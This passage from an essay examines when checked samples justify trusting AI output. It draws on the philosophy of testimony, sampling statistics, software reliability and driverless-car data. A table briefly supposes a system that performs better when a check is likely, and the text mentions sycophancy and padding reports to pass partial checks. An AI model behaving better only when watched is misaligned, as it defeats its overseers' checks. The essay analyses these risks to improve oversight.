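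Offices that produce documents may have the same problem. Tate and Yang write in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that the author of a report used to do about 80 percent of the work and the reviewer 20 percent, and that AI has reversed these shares. Someone can now generate a plausible 50-page report in half an hour and leave an expert to spend hours correcting it. Overloaded experts sometimes "let it go". Tate and Yang base this largely on a discussion with people from industry, so the percentages are rough.

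Reviewers could also lose the skills they need. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and stops noticing what a contract leaves out. The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before they started using AI, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it afterward.

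*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 29.7 percent of procedures before the period and 30.0 percent after it. But these doctors still examined every patient themselves while the AI pointed out possible polyps, so they gave up much less practice than an official who no longer opens files.

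### A company that doubled its output

If human review were an important safeguard, we might expect quality to fall when review declines. He and colleagues looked for this effect at the software firm whose code changes outgrew its pool of reviewers, following 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the changes each engineer completed. By April 2026, developers were proposing 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025, and the firm labeled about 90 percent of all changes as AI-authored.

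The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Reviewers approved roughly half of all changes without comment throughout the period. Yet the share of changes that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly.

A stable revert rate is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because developers can only revert a bad change if they notice it. If 4 percent of changes have a serious defect and developers revert half of those, the revert rate is 2 percent. It is also 2 percent if 8 percent have a serious defect and developers revert only a quarter. Some defects become obvious even without review, because the program crashes or customers complain. A stable rate is therefore fairly good evidence that the changes did not break the product more often, but poor evidence about security holes that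 nobody has found yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

Developers can also repair a bad change instead of undoing it. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all changes grew 1.8-fold, but they can't tell whether the extra fixes were for old code or new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which suggests the extra fixes weren't for the AI-written code.

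He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, which seems right. This is evidence against the view that disaster follows as soon as people stop reading, but it doesn't show that the remaining human reviews were worth much. The lost reviews may never have caught many serious defects, or better AI models and automated reviewers may have made up for their loss.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides some evidence that people still hold back AI-written work. The study used data on more than 100,000 people to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools together raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180 percent, but developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that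 people still do, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. If they are right, human review was more than nominal, because nominal review would not have slowed the work.

However, a release can contain any number of commits, so developers may just have put more unread code into each release. The study also found more new apps in app stores but no increase in their total use. The new apps may be worse, or users may not have discovered them yet. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from data such as ratings and downloads.

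### Oversight without reading everything

The main reply to the skeptics is that people can oversee a system without reading all of its output. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient. They also describe systemic oversight, in which people watch results across many cases and redesign or retrain the system, and compliance oversight, in which someone enforces the rules, for example by ordering a hospital to retrain its system after patients complain. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

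By this standard, the head of the office can oversee version 5 even though officials don't open most files. She could have people read every file that contains handwriting, check a sample of the other summaries, and suspend the system if the sample contains too many errors. This works only if a bad result has consequences. Jarmak contrasts a gate that stops rejected work with an advisory review, which may record the rejection but let the work go ahead.

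The office could also measure how often its officials catch errors before signing. AESIA recommends a mode in which the system makes deliberate errors to test the people who use it. If the head put 50 false summaries into a month's batch and officials signed all 50, she would know that their signatures were no evidence that a summary was correct. She would have to withdraw the false summaries before they affected anybody's benefits.

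Skeptics can accept this and still object that it does little for the claimant whose summary is wrong today. Suspending version 5 next month prevents later errors but doesn't correct decisions officials have already made. It also depends on someone noticing the problem, and a small sample can easily miss rare but serious errors. Naito argues that if a second AI system did the checking, people would have to verify that system too.

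Targeted human review may also need more people than the office has. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's output and 29.6 percent of the other's. At the lower rate, the office would have to review 29,600 summaries a month, about a hundred times what it can check, though its summaries may need much less review.

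Naito's argument does not entirely rule out the reply, because *The Supervision Paradox* does not cover fields where statistical checks can establish whether output is correct. Much of the disagreement about the office is therefore over whether 300 checks are enough to establish that its output is correct.

The two sides disagree less about who should take the blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent, which is also what Elish's term describes. Jarmak recommends assigning responsibility only to people who have control. Under that rule, officials in the office would answer for the decisions they make from the summaries, and the head, who can change or suspend version 5, would answer for how often the summaries are wrong. Officials would no longer have to certify that a summary matches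 a file they have never opened.

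## Is anyone's base of checked cases large enough?

Even three hundred checks a month is more than almost anyone has done for human testimony. Coady turned this lack of checking into the narrow-base objection to Hume. Hume says that we trust witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts, and Coady asks who "we" are. If Hume means everybody, the experience is vast, but each person knows about nearly all of it only through other people's reports. If he means one person, there is little experience to go on. Coady points out that "many of us have never seen a baby born" (quoted in Shogenji 2006, *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*). Most of us haven't examined the circulation of the blood or the geography of the world either, yet we believe what we are told about them.

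Hume does slide from one meaning to the other. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, cites Hume's remark that a dead man's return to life "has never been observed in any age or country", which nobody could know from their own experience. Lipton compares him to the logician who wrote to Bertrand Russell that she was a solipsist and was surprised that there were no others. *Is Hume really a reductivist?* replies that Coady misreads Hume, who had no theory of testimony and thought it natural simply to accept what we are told. But the objection applies to anyone who accepts its premises, whatever Hume thought:

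1. A hearer is justified in believing what she is told only if she has good reason to think that testimony is generally reliable.
2. That reason must be a generalization from cases in which someone compared a report with the facts.
3. She can count only the comparisons she made herself, because she knows about other people's only through testimony.
4. She has made few comparisons, on few subjects.
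5. So few cases cannot support a generalization about testimony as a whole.
6. Therefore, she is not justified in believing what she is told.

Coady finds this conclusion absurd and rejects the first premise, as a non-reductionist would. Reductionists who keep that premise have to reject one of the others.

The head of the office needs a much narrower generalization, namely that version 5 reliably summarizes files like hers. Three hundred checks of one system on one task are more than most people have made of their own doctor. She can also choose what to check, whereas people mostly check testimony by accident, such as when someone tells them a bus is coming and it does or doesn't arrive.

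She still has only her reader's word for the results. Lipton recounts an objection of Coady's that also applies to her. A single report belongs to many types at once, such as medical, geographical and empirical, and the hearer may have a good record for one type and none for another. Similarly, a summary might come from a file that is long, handwritten and about somebody with two employers. If the office sorts its files into 60 types, it has an average of five checks a month for each. Lipton is not very impressed by this objection, because every induction faces the same difficulty. That is true, but the office still has to find out which types matter.

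### Pooling other people's checks

The most obvious reply is to let hearers use each other's checks. Lipton considers a version of this on Hume's behalf. A person begins by comparing what her acquaintances say with what she has seen herself. Once she has found them reliable, she accepts their judgment about whom else to trust, and her trust gradually extends to strangers. A more careful person would keep separate records for what her acquaintances saw and what they only heard. Lipton doubts that this can work, because a few direct checks would have to support trust in an enormous number of strangers.

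If the question is whether testimony in general is reliable, pooling also looks circular, since the pool consists of testimony. This problem is less serious for AI, because the head uses people's reports to judge a machine. Suppose 200 offices use version 5 and each checks 300 summaries a month. She can then draw on reports of 60,000 checks a month. A strict reductionist would still object to her relying on those reports, but no more than to her relying on her own reader. The narrow-base objection is therefore weaker against trust in a particular AI system than against trust in people.

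This holds only if people did the checking. If the other offices had version 5 compare the summaries with the files, the pool would consist of version 5's assessments of its own work.

The pool can also mislead her if some offices leave it. Suppose 150 offices find errors in 1 percent of summaries and 50 offices, which have messier files, find errors in 9 percent. The average is 3 percent. If the 50 offices cancel their contracts and stop reporting, the remaining pool shows 1 percent, and a new office with messy files would have no warning that its error rate could be higher.

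### Inductions that need few cases

Some generalizations need hardly any cases to support them. Frederick Schmitt's examples are the color of a bird species and the melting temperature of a metal. A chemist who has melted one piece of pure tin doesn't need to melt hundreds more. Schmitt suggests this may be because the properties are necessarily connected, and that if testimony were necessarily connected with probable truth, a few checks might be enough for it too.

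Michaelian (2008), in *Testimony as a Natural Kind*, develops this suggestion after conceding that he knows no way to answer the objection if hearers can only count cases. He argues that testimony is probably a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not we have a word for it. He adopts the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory that the members of a kind share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. A member can lack some of them, so a false report can still be testimony. For testimony, the cluster includes being honest and usually accurate, and the mechanism is the disposition to tell the truth that Reid described.

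Michaelian supports this with an argument from evolution. Animals that keep acting on false signals tend not to survive, and signaling cannot last unless it benefits receivers as well as senders, so signals have to be accurate fairly often. Michaelian thinks that similar pressures made people mostly honest. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1978 that animals signal to manipulate each other, which would give us little reason to expect honest signals, but they revised their view in 1984 to take account of the receivers.

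Michaelian's argument covers less than Coady's objection. He restricts it to everyday matters that any normal speaker can observe, such as the way to the post office or the latest cricket score, because an honest speaker is likely to be right about those. It gives us no reason to believe what people say about matters outside that range, such as the circulation of the blood.

A few checks also cannot show how reliable a source is, because accuracy is a rate, unlike the melting point of pure tin, which is the same in every sample. A source that is right 90 percent of the time will give three true reports in a row 73 percent of the time, and one that is right only 60 percent of the time will still do so 22 percent of the time. Three true reports therefore do little to distinguish the two sources.

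John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that facts about the subject determine when a few cases are enough, and that no general rule does, whether about natural kinds or anything else. His main example is Marie Curie's work on radium. Curie had only a few tenths of a gram of radium, extracted from several tons of uranium ore residue, but she concluded from it how radium chloride crystallizes in general. She could do so because a century of research had shown that a substance generally has one characteristic crystal form. She also knew that radium behaves very much like barium, and chemists already knew the crystals of barium chloride.

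Curie also had to generalize the right property. All her samples had been in her laboratory, but that didn't justify concluding that all radium chloride is there. Even a crystal's exact shape can be the wrong property. Table salt normally forms cubes, but it can form octahedra when urea is present, so crystallographers had to find a more abstract description that fits both shapes. Norton (2021), in *Author's responses*, later limited Curie's conclusion to samples prepared "under comparable conditions", since changes in temperature or impurities might have produced different crystals.

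Norton distinguishes between whether an induction is good and whether anyone knows that it is. If the background fact is true, the induction is good, even if the person making it has never thought about that fact. But to know that the induction is good, a person has to know the fact. This matters to the head of the office, who has to defend her choice of supplier to other people.

### What would keep a model accurate?

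For version 5, one candidate for the background fact is that the same trained network writes every summary under the same instructions, which makes its output more uniform than the work of a human staff. All 300 checks are therefore about the same source. If 100 clerks wrote the summaries, 300 checks would come to three per clerk, and the office could learn little about a careless clerk from the record of a careful one.

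But one source can be much more accurate on some material than on other material, as the system that read clinical notes was. Using version 5 instead of clerks mostly removes the worry about differences between people, but the office still has to worry about differences between files. "Comparable conditions" would have to cover the quality of the scan, the length of the file and anything else that affects the result. Curie could draw on a century of crystallography to judge which conditions mattered, and the office has nothing similar for language models.

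Training is the closest thing a model has to Michaelian's mechanism. Developers adjust a model to produce more of the output that scores well, which favors accuracy as long as the scoring separates true output from false. Where it doesn't, training favors output that looks right whether or not it is true, as happens with sycophancy.

The argument from evolution also depends on receivers being harmed by the falsehoods they believe. A programmer who accepts bad code may suffer when the program crashes, and will then complain to the supplier. In the office, a false summary harms the claimant, and the official who believed it may never find out. If version 5 often leaves out medical reports, there may be little pressure on anyone to fix it. By Michaelian's reasoning, we should expect AI systems to become accurate first where their mistakes cause trouble for their users.

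Because version 5 is so uniform, one error can be evidence about many files. If the reader catches it misreading "03/04" in one file, and the mistake comes from how the system handles dates, the reader has reason to doubt every file with dates in that form. A single correct date is weaker evidence that the system reads the others correctly, since it may have got that one right only because another page spelled out the month.

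A few successful checks would be enough if the office understood how the system reached its answer. Suppose ordinary software copies the leaving date from a fixed box on a typed form, and version 5 only puts the date into a sentence. People understand how copying works and how it can fail, so a dozen checks might justify relying on that date, but they would not justify relying on version 5's choice of which medical evidence to mention.

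### Explaining a good record

Another way to escape the objection is to deny that trust must come from counting cases. A doctor can infer an infection from a patient's symptoms because the infection would explain them. *Inferring and Explaining* quotes the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who thinks we accept testimony in a similar way. The hearer first infers that the speaker says something because he believes it, not because he would gain from saying it. She then infers that he believes it because he saw it happen, not because his memory deceived him.

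Lipton also favors inference to the best explanation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Fricker and Malmgren among others who use it to defend reductionism. In Lipton's example, a traveler believes a ticket seller who says a return ticket to Sheffield costs 36 pounds, but would not have believed 36 pence or 36,000 pounds. The best explanation for the seller saying 36 pounds is that this is the price, while a mistake or a joke would better explain the other two answers.

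Lipton accepts that this does not fully solve the problem of the narrow base. The traveler needs to know something about railways and prices to judge which explanation is best, and she learned much of that from other people. Lipton thinks there is little hope of justifying trust from premises that don't depend on testimony. He aims to show that we assess testimony by the same rules as other evidence. That is enough for the office, because it can still rely on human testimony.

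Harman's first step is hard to apply to an AI system, because people dispute whether such systems believe anything. The office can leave it out and ask what best explains the system's record. If the reader checks 300 summaries and finds nothing wrong, one explanation is that version 5 is accurate on files of every kind the office handles. There are others:

| Rival explanation | How the office could test it |
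|---|---|
| The checked files were easy ones | Check long and handwritten files |
| The reader missed the errors | Plant some errors and see whether she finds them |
| The supplier had tuned version 5 on the files the office used | Use files that are newer than version 5 |
| The system does better when a check is likely | Check summaries that officials have already used |

*Inferring and Explaining* gives an example much like the first row. Someone believes a friend is a good teacher, but has watched him teach only specialized courses that would interest philosophy and psychology students.

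Another 300 checks of the same kind would not help the office decide between these explanations, because we would expect those checks to go well whichever one is true. Planting 20 errors could help more. If the reader finds 18 of them, she probably didn't miss many similar errors in the first 300 checks. The number of checks, which the narrow-base objection focuses on, can matter less than whether a check would have come out differently if a rival explanation were true.

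The explanations can also compete when they are compatible. Lipton describes someone who suspects a blown fuse because their computer won't turn on. When they notice that the computer is unplugged, they lose their reason to suspect the fuse, although it might be blown as well. Likewise, if the head learns that all 300 files were short and typed, she loses much of her reason to think that version 5 can cope with the others, though it still might.

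In many of these arguments, scientists show that one explanation is better than the rivals they have considered, then treat it as the best there could be. Norton agrees with a critic who objects to this last step, which assumes that nobody has overlooked a better explanation. The assumption is riskier for AI than for human witnesses, because people have had thousands of years to learn how witnesses go wrong and only a few years to learn how language models do.

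*David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony* finds a related idea in Hume. On this reading, we learn about human nature from cases in which reports match the facts, and that knowledge justifies trust. Jack Lyons has also defended reductionism by appealing to what we know about how people think. A little experience could then justify trust in many reports, since someone who understands why people lie can apply that understanding to strangers. Shogenji objects that we learned much of what we know about human nature from testimony, so the original problem returns. Knowledge of human nature is also much less useful to the office for judging version 5 than for judging its supplier.

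### How weak evidence adds up

Shogenji thinks that hearers have far more evidence than Coady allows. Someone who hears that it is snowing in Maine might not go there, but she might see snow on the roof of a southbound train. This seems to confirm the report. But her belief that southbound trains usually come from Maine rests only on what people have told her, so she seems to have used testimony to check testimony.

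Shogenji's solution is to treat the reliability of testimony as the hypothesis she is testing. She takes it as given that people *said* these things about the snow and the trains, but not that they were right. If testimony is generally reliable, she should expect snow on the roof, and otherwise she has no particular reason to expect it. Seeing the snow therefore supports the hypothesis. Let *C* be the hypothesis that testimony is credible, *T* what people have told her, and *N* what she sees for herself. Then

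$$\text{if } P(N \mid C, T) > P(N \mid T), \text{ then } P(C \mid N, T) > P(C \mid T).$$

People constantly come across confirmation of claims they never set out to check. Shogenji calls this tacit confirmation and argues that many small pieces of it add up to a good reason for trust.

The office also gets tacit confirmation when letters reach the addresses in the summaries and when the employers named there remember the claimants. How much this helps depends on how much more likely these events are if version 5 is reliable than if it isn't. If each is 1.05 times as likely, one event barely changes the odds that version 5 is reliable, but 100 independent events multiply those odds by 1.05<sup>100</sup>, or about 130.

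But when version 5 leaves out a medical report, the official usually notices nothing. If she would notice nothing however often the system omits reports, the ratio is 1, and even a million uneventful cases leave the odds unchanged. Tacit confirmation could therefore give the office good reason to trust the names and addresses without giving it any reason to think the summaries are complete.

### Are copies of a model independent witnesses?

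The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Alvin Goldman, among others, with a Bayesian account of how hearers can acquire positive reasons to believe a speaker. Bayesian reasoning also explains why agreement between witnesses is so persuasive. Suppose two witnesses, who are each right 90 percent of the time and whose errors are independent, give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. If both answers were equally likely at first, the one they give has about a 98.8 percent chance of being right. But Lipton notes that agreement may also be a sign of collusion, or of a common source that is unreliable.

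More generally, let *e* be the error rate of each witness, and *s* the probability that the second is wrong when the first is wrong. The probability that an answer they agree on is right is

$$\frac{1-2e+es}{1-2e+2es}.$$

If each witness is wrong in 10 percent of cases (*e*) and their errors are independent, the second witness repeats 10 percent of the first one's errors (*s*), and an answer they agree on has a 98.8 percent probability of being right. That probability falls to 94.4 percent if the second witness repeats half of the first one's errors. If it repeats all of them, the probability is 90 percent, the same as with one witness.

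Two copies of version 5 are somewhere between these extremes. They use the same trained network, so if they get the same file and the same instructions, only chance can make their answers differ. It sometimes does, and the models that Vardi and Sedoc tested reversed some of their recommendations when asked the same question again. But the copies learned the same things and have the same gaps. If 5 percent of files mislead every copy in the same way, a majority vote among a thousand copies will still be wrong about those files, though the office could easily mistake the vote for a thousand independent checks.

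Systems from different suppliers are probably more independent, though they may have learned from much of the same text. The office can test this with the files its reader has already checked. If two systems each get about 2 percent of files wrong and their errors are independent, both will get the same file wrong about 0.04 percent of the time. With 300 checks a month, the reader would find a shared error about once every eight months. Two shared errors in one month would be a strong sign that the errors are connected.

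Finding no shared errors would show much less. If the second system repeated a tenth of the first one's errors, five times as many as expected if their errors were independent, the reader would still have about a one-in-six chance of finding none in three months. An office may therefore check enough cases to estimate how often one system is wrong, but too few to establish that two systems are wrong independently.

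## What a checked sample can and cannot show

How precisely the office can estimate version 5's error rate depends on how many summaries it checks, and hardly at all on what share of the output they make up. Suppose the reader draws 300 summaries at random, so that each has the same chance of a check, and finds 6 errors. The estimated error rate is 2 percent. Its standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically fall from the truth, is

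$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}},$$

where *p* is the error rate, *n* the number of checks and *N* the number of summaries. The first factor comes to 0.81 percentage points and doesn't involve *N*. The second factor is 0.9985 for 100,000 summaries, so it changes almost nothing. If the office had only 1,000 summaries, 300 checks would cover 30 percent of them instead of 0.3 percent, but the standard error would fall only to 0.68 points. Halving it in the larger office would take about 1,200 checks.

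This arithmetic requires random selection. If the reader picks only thin files, she learns about thin files.

### The rule of three

The formula breaks down when the reader finds no errors, because it then puts the uncertainty at zero. A better approach is to ask how high the error rate could be without making a clean sample very unlikely. If the rate is *p*, the probability that *n* random checks find nothing wrong is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives

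$$n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3.$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 checks find no errors, the statistical rule of three puts version 5's error rate below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That still allows up to about 1,000 wrong summaries in a month's 100,000.

The bound rises to about 1.6 percent if the reader finds one error and 2.1 percent if she finds two. It also assumes that she notices every error in the summaries she checks. If she misses one in three, finding no errors in 300 summaries gives a bound of 1.5 percent, the same as if she had checked 200 and missed nothing.

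"95 percent confidence" means that a system with an error rate above 1 percent would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 1 percent. That probability also depends on what the office knew beforehand. Suppose that 99 in 100 systems of this kind have an error rate of 1.5 percent, and the other has a rate of 0.1 percent. After 300 clean checks, version 5 would still have a 59 percent probability of being one of the systems with a 1.5 percent error rate.

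The bound gives a claimant some reassurance, since a summary picked at random from a batch with fewer than 1 percent errors is very probably right. But it is less reassuring once somebody knows more about the file. Suppose the office sorts its files into 60 types, and five of the checks involve the claimant's type. If those five find no errors, they rule out only error rates above 45 percent for that type.

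### A low error rate and a flawless batch

The same 300 checks are almost useless for showing that the batch contains no errors. If exactly one of the 100,000 summaries is wrong, the reader has a 99.7 percent chance of missing it.

| Wrong summaries in 100,000 | Chance that 300 random checks find none |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 97.0% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% |

The checks can distinguish a flawless batch from one with 1,000 errors, but not from one with ten. If someone initially thinks a batch is equally likely to have no errors or one error, finding no errors in the sample should raise their confidence that the batch is flawless from 50 percent to only 50.08 percent.

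The share of the output that the office checks does matter for finding a single error. If it checks 0.3 percent of the summaries, it has a 0.3 percent chance of checking the one with the error. For a 95 percent chance of finding it, the office would have to check 95,000 of the 100,000 summaries.

### The predictive value of a pass

The problem also arises within a single long document. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model a reviewer who has time to check only some of the claims in an AI-written work but must accept or reject all of it. The work has *n* claims, and it is either sound or contains *f* false ones. The reviewer checks *b* claims at random and passes the work if they are all true. A sound work always passes. A faulty one passes with probability

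$$q=\frac{\binom{n-f}{b}}{\binom{n}{b}},$$

which is the number of ways to pick *b* claims that avoid the false ones, divided by the number of ways to pick any *b* claims. If the reviewer thought beforehand that the work had a probability *p* of being sound, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is sound now that it has passed:

$$\text{predictive value of a pass}=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}.$$

Suppose a reviewer checks five claims, chosen at random, from a report with 10 claims, two of which are false if the report is faulty. Of the 252 ways to choose the five, 56 avoid both false claims, so a faulty report passes 22 percent of the time. If the reviewer started at even odds, a pass raises the probability that the report is sound from 0.5 to 0.82. If the report has 80 claims, a faulty one still has only two false ones, and the reviewer still checks five, a faulty report passes 88 percent of the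 time. A pass then raises the probability that the report is sound only to 0.53.

As the reports got longer, the pass rate for all reports rose from 61 to 94 percent. A manager who watched only the pass rate might think quality had improved, although the only change was that each faulty report had more true claims alongside its false ones. An author could exploit this by padding a report with true but trivial statements.

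Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on works they assembled from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two collections of claims labeled by whether evidence supports them. For each combination of settings, they built 1,000 sound works and 1,000 faulty ones and simulated 20 random checks of each. The results matched the formulas closely, but this was almost guaranteed because the simulation sampled claims at random and took the labels as correct, as the model assumes. The test therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how errors are distributed in reports written by AI systems.

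The formulas also show why checking must grow with length when errors are few. Each false claim escapes the check with probability 1 − *b*/*n*, so a faulty work passes with a probability of about

$$\left(1-\frac{b}{n}\right)^f.$$

If the work is equally likely to contain two false claims or none, the reviewer has to check half of the claims for a pass to raise the probability that there are none to 0.8. That means checking five claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80. Reaching 0.9 requires checking about two-thirds, or seven out of 10 and 53 out of 80.

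Length matters much less if the number of errors grows with it. When Bańka and Chudziak made a fifth of the claims false in every faulty work, the value of five checks fell only from 0.82 at 10 claims to 0.76 at 80. Sloppy work is easy to catch at any length. Partial checks are least informative about work that is nearly all correct but has one or two serious mistakes, and we should expect more such work as AI systems improve.

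How high the value needs to be depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak show that accepting a work after a pass makes sense only if the predictive value is at least

$$\frac{L}{V+L},$$

where *V* is the benefit of accepting a sound work and *L* the loss from accepting a faulty one. If a faulty report does nine times as much harm as a sound one does good, the threshold is 0.9. The 80-claim report, at 0.53, would be acceptable only if the harm was no more than about 1.1 times the benefit.

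The model assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If she misses one in three of the false claims she checks, the value of a pass for the 10-claim report drops from 0.82 to 0.70. The model also treats all false claims as equally serious. A reviewer could use her five checks on the claims that would do the most damage if they were wrong, which would make a pass more useful than the formula implies.

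A reviewer's confidence after the check also depends heavily on their confidence before it. For the 80-claim report, a pass should raise a reviewer's confidence from 95 percent to 95.6 percent, or from 10 percent to 11 percent.

Assuming the same starting odds for longer works also overstates their chance of being sound. If each claim independently has a 1 percent chance of being false, a 10-claim report has a 90 percent chance of being sound, but an 80-claim report has only a 45 percent chance. If the reviewer already knows that rate, five clean checks give her no information about the other 75 claims. Her confidence in the report rises to 47 percent only because five fewer claims could be wrong.

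### Errors too rare to find by sampling

Some errors are so serious that even a very low rate is too high. Suppose the head of the office worries that, when a claimant is hiding from a violent partner, version 5 will put the claimant's address in a summary the partner can read. She will accept at most one such error per million summaries. By the rule of three, she needs about three million clean checks, which would take her reader more than 800 years. If the reader found one such error, she would need about 4.7 million checks in total. A system that just met her standard would make this error about once every ten months.

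Aircraft engineers faced the same difficulty decades ago. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, it would fail on average once in about ten billion hours. Engineers running a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

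Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered ways to avoid such long tests. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment they cite, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

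Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But if shared weaknesses make them fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably still reveal no joint failure. Engineers could easily conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of hundreds. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

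Testing is more practical for a system that people use rarely and can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could expect to finish testing in 1.3 years. The office can't test Version 5 this quickly. Version 5 could write three million practice summaries much faster than the office needs them, but someone at the office would need half an hour to decide whether each one is correct.

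Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after a period without failures. If they knew nothing about the program beforehand and it has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

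A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running perfectly for another 1,000. The office can use the same formula for its summaries, dividing the number checked by the total. After 300 clean checks, and with no other information, the probability that the remaining 99,700 summaries are all correct is 300/100,000, or 0.3 percent.

Prior knowledge can improve these odds, but most of the confidence has to come from that knowledge. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but they can test it for only 1,000. They essentially have to believe those odds before the test begins. A good history with the same development method is not enough. If the method has succeeded in all ten previous projects, and they knew nothing about it before those, the probability of success on the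 next one is 11/12, or about 92 percent. That would be reassuring for many purposes, but it leaves an 8 percent chance that the next product will miss its target.

Some complex systems turn out to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using many of them for a long time. In data from other large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, so measuring reliability this way can take very long.

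### Driverless cars

Driverless cars raise the same problem because fatal crashes are rare. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives

$$\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

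That is the most favorable case, because it assumes nobody dies. If driverless cars had a death rate 20 percent lower than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of showing that they were safer at all. For a 5 percent improvement, they would need 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher than for human drivers.

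In a study for the research organization RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove driverless cars safe by test-driving them before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance needed in the most favorable case, in which nobody dies, but Waymo's record includes at least one death. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In one of them, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car was entering a parking lot. The rider landed in front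 of another vehicle and died in the hospital. Waymo may not have been to blame, but the human death rate also counts crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

The evidence about serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while its cars had about three. Chance could have kept that number low, but the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval is only about nine. So a few hundred million miles can be enough to show a very large improvement, even if billions would be needed to show a small one.

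The same may soon be true of deaths. If Waymo's cars have a death rate 80 percent below the national rate, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they are safer. They drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so they could reach that total by the end of 2027 or early 2028. The distance needed depends on how deadly human driving is on the streets Waymo uses, which may differ from the national average.

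Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and Waymo's cars drive only a tiny fraction of that. This gap hardly affects the precision of a comparison between them. Waymo explains that when one group has driven much farther than the other, precision depends almost entirely on the group with fewer miles. In an earlier analysis of 71 million of Waymo's own miles, precision was almost the same whether the human record covered 100 million miles or trillions.

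Waymo has an interest in these results, but an independent study found broadly similar ones. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher than for humans, but the sample there was too small to support much of a conclusion.

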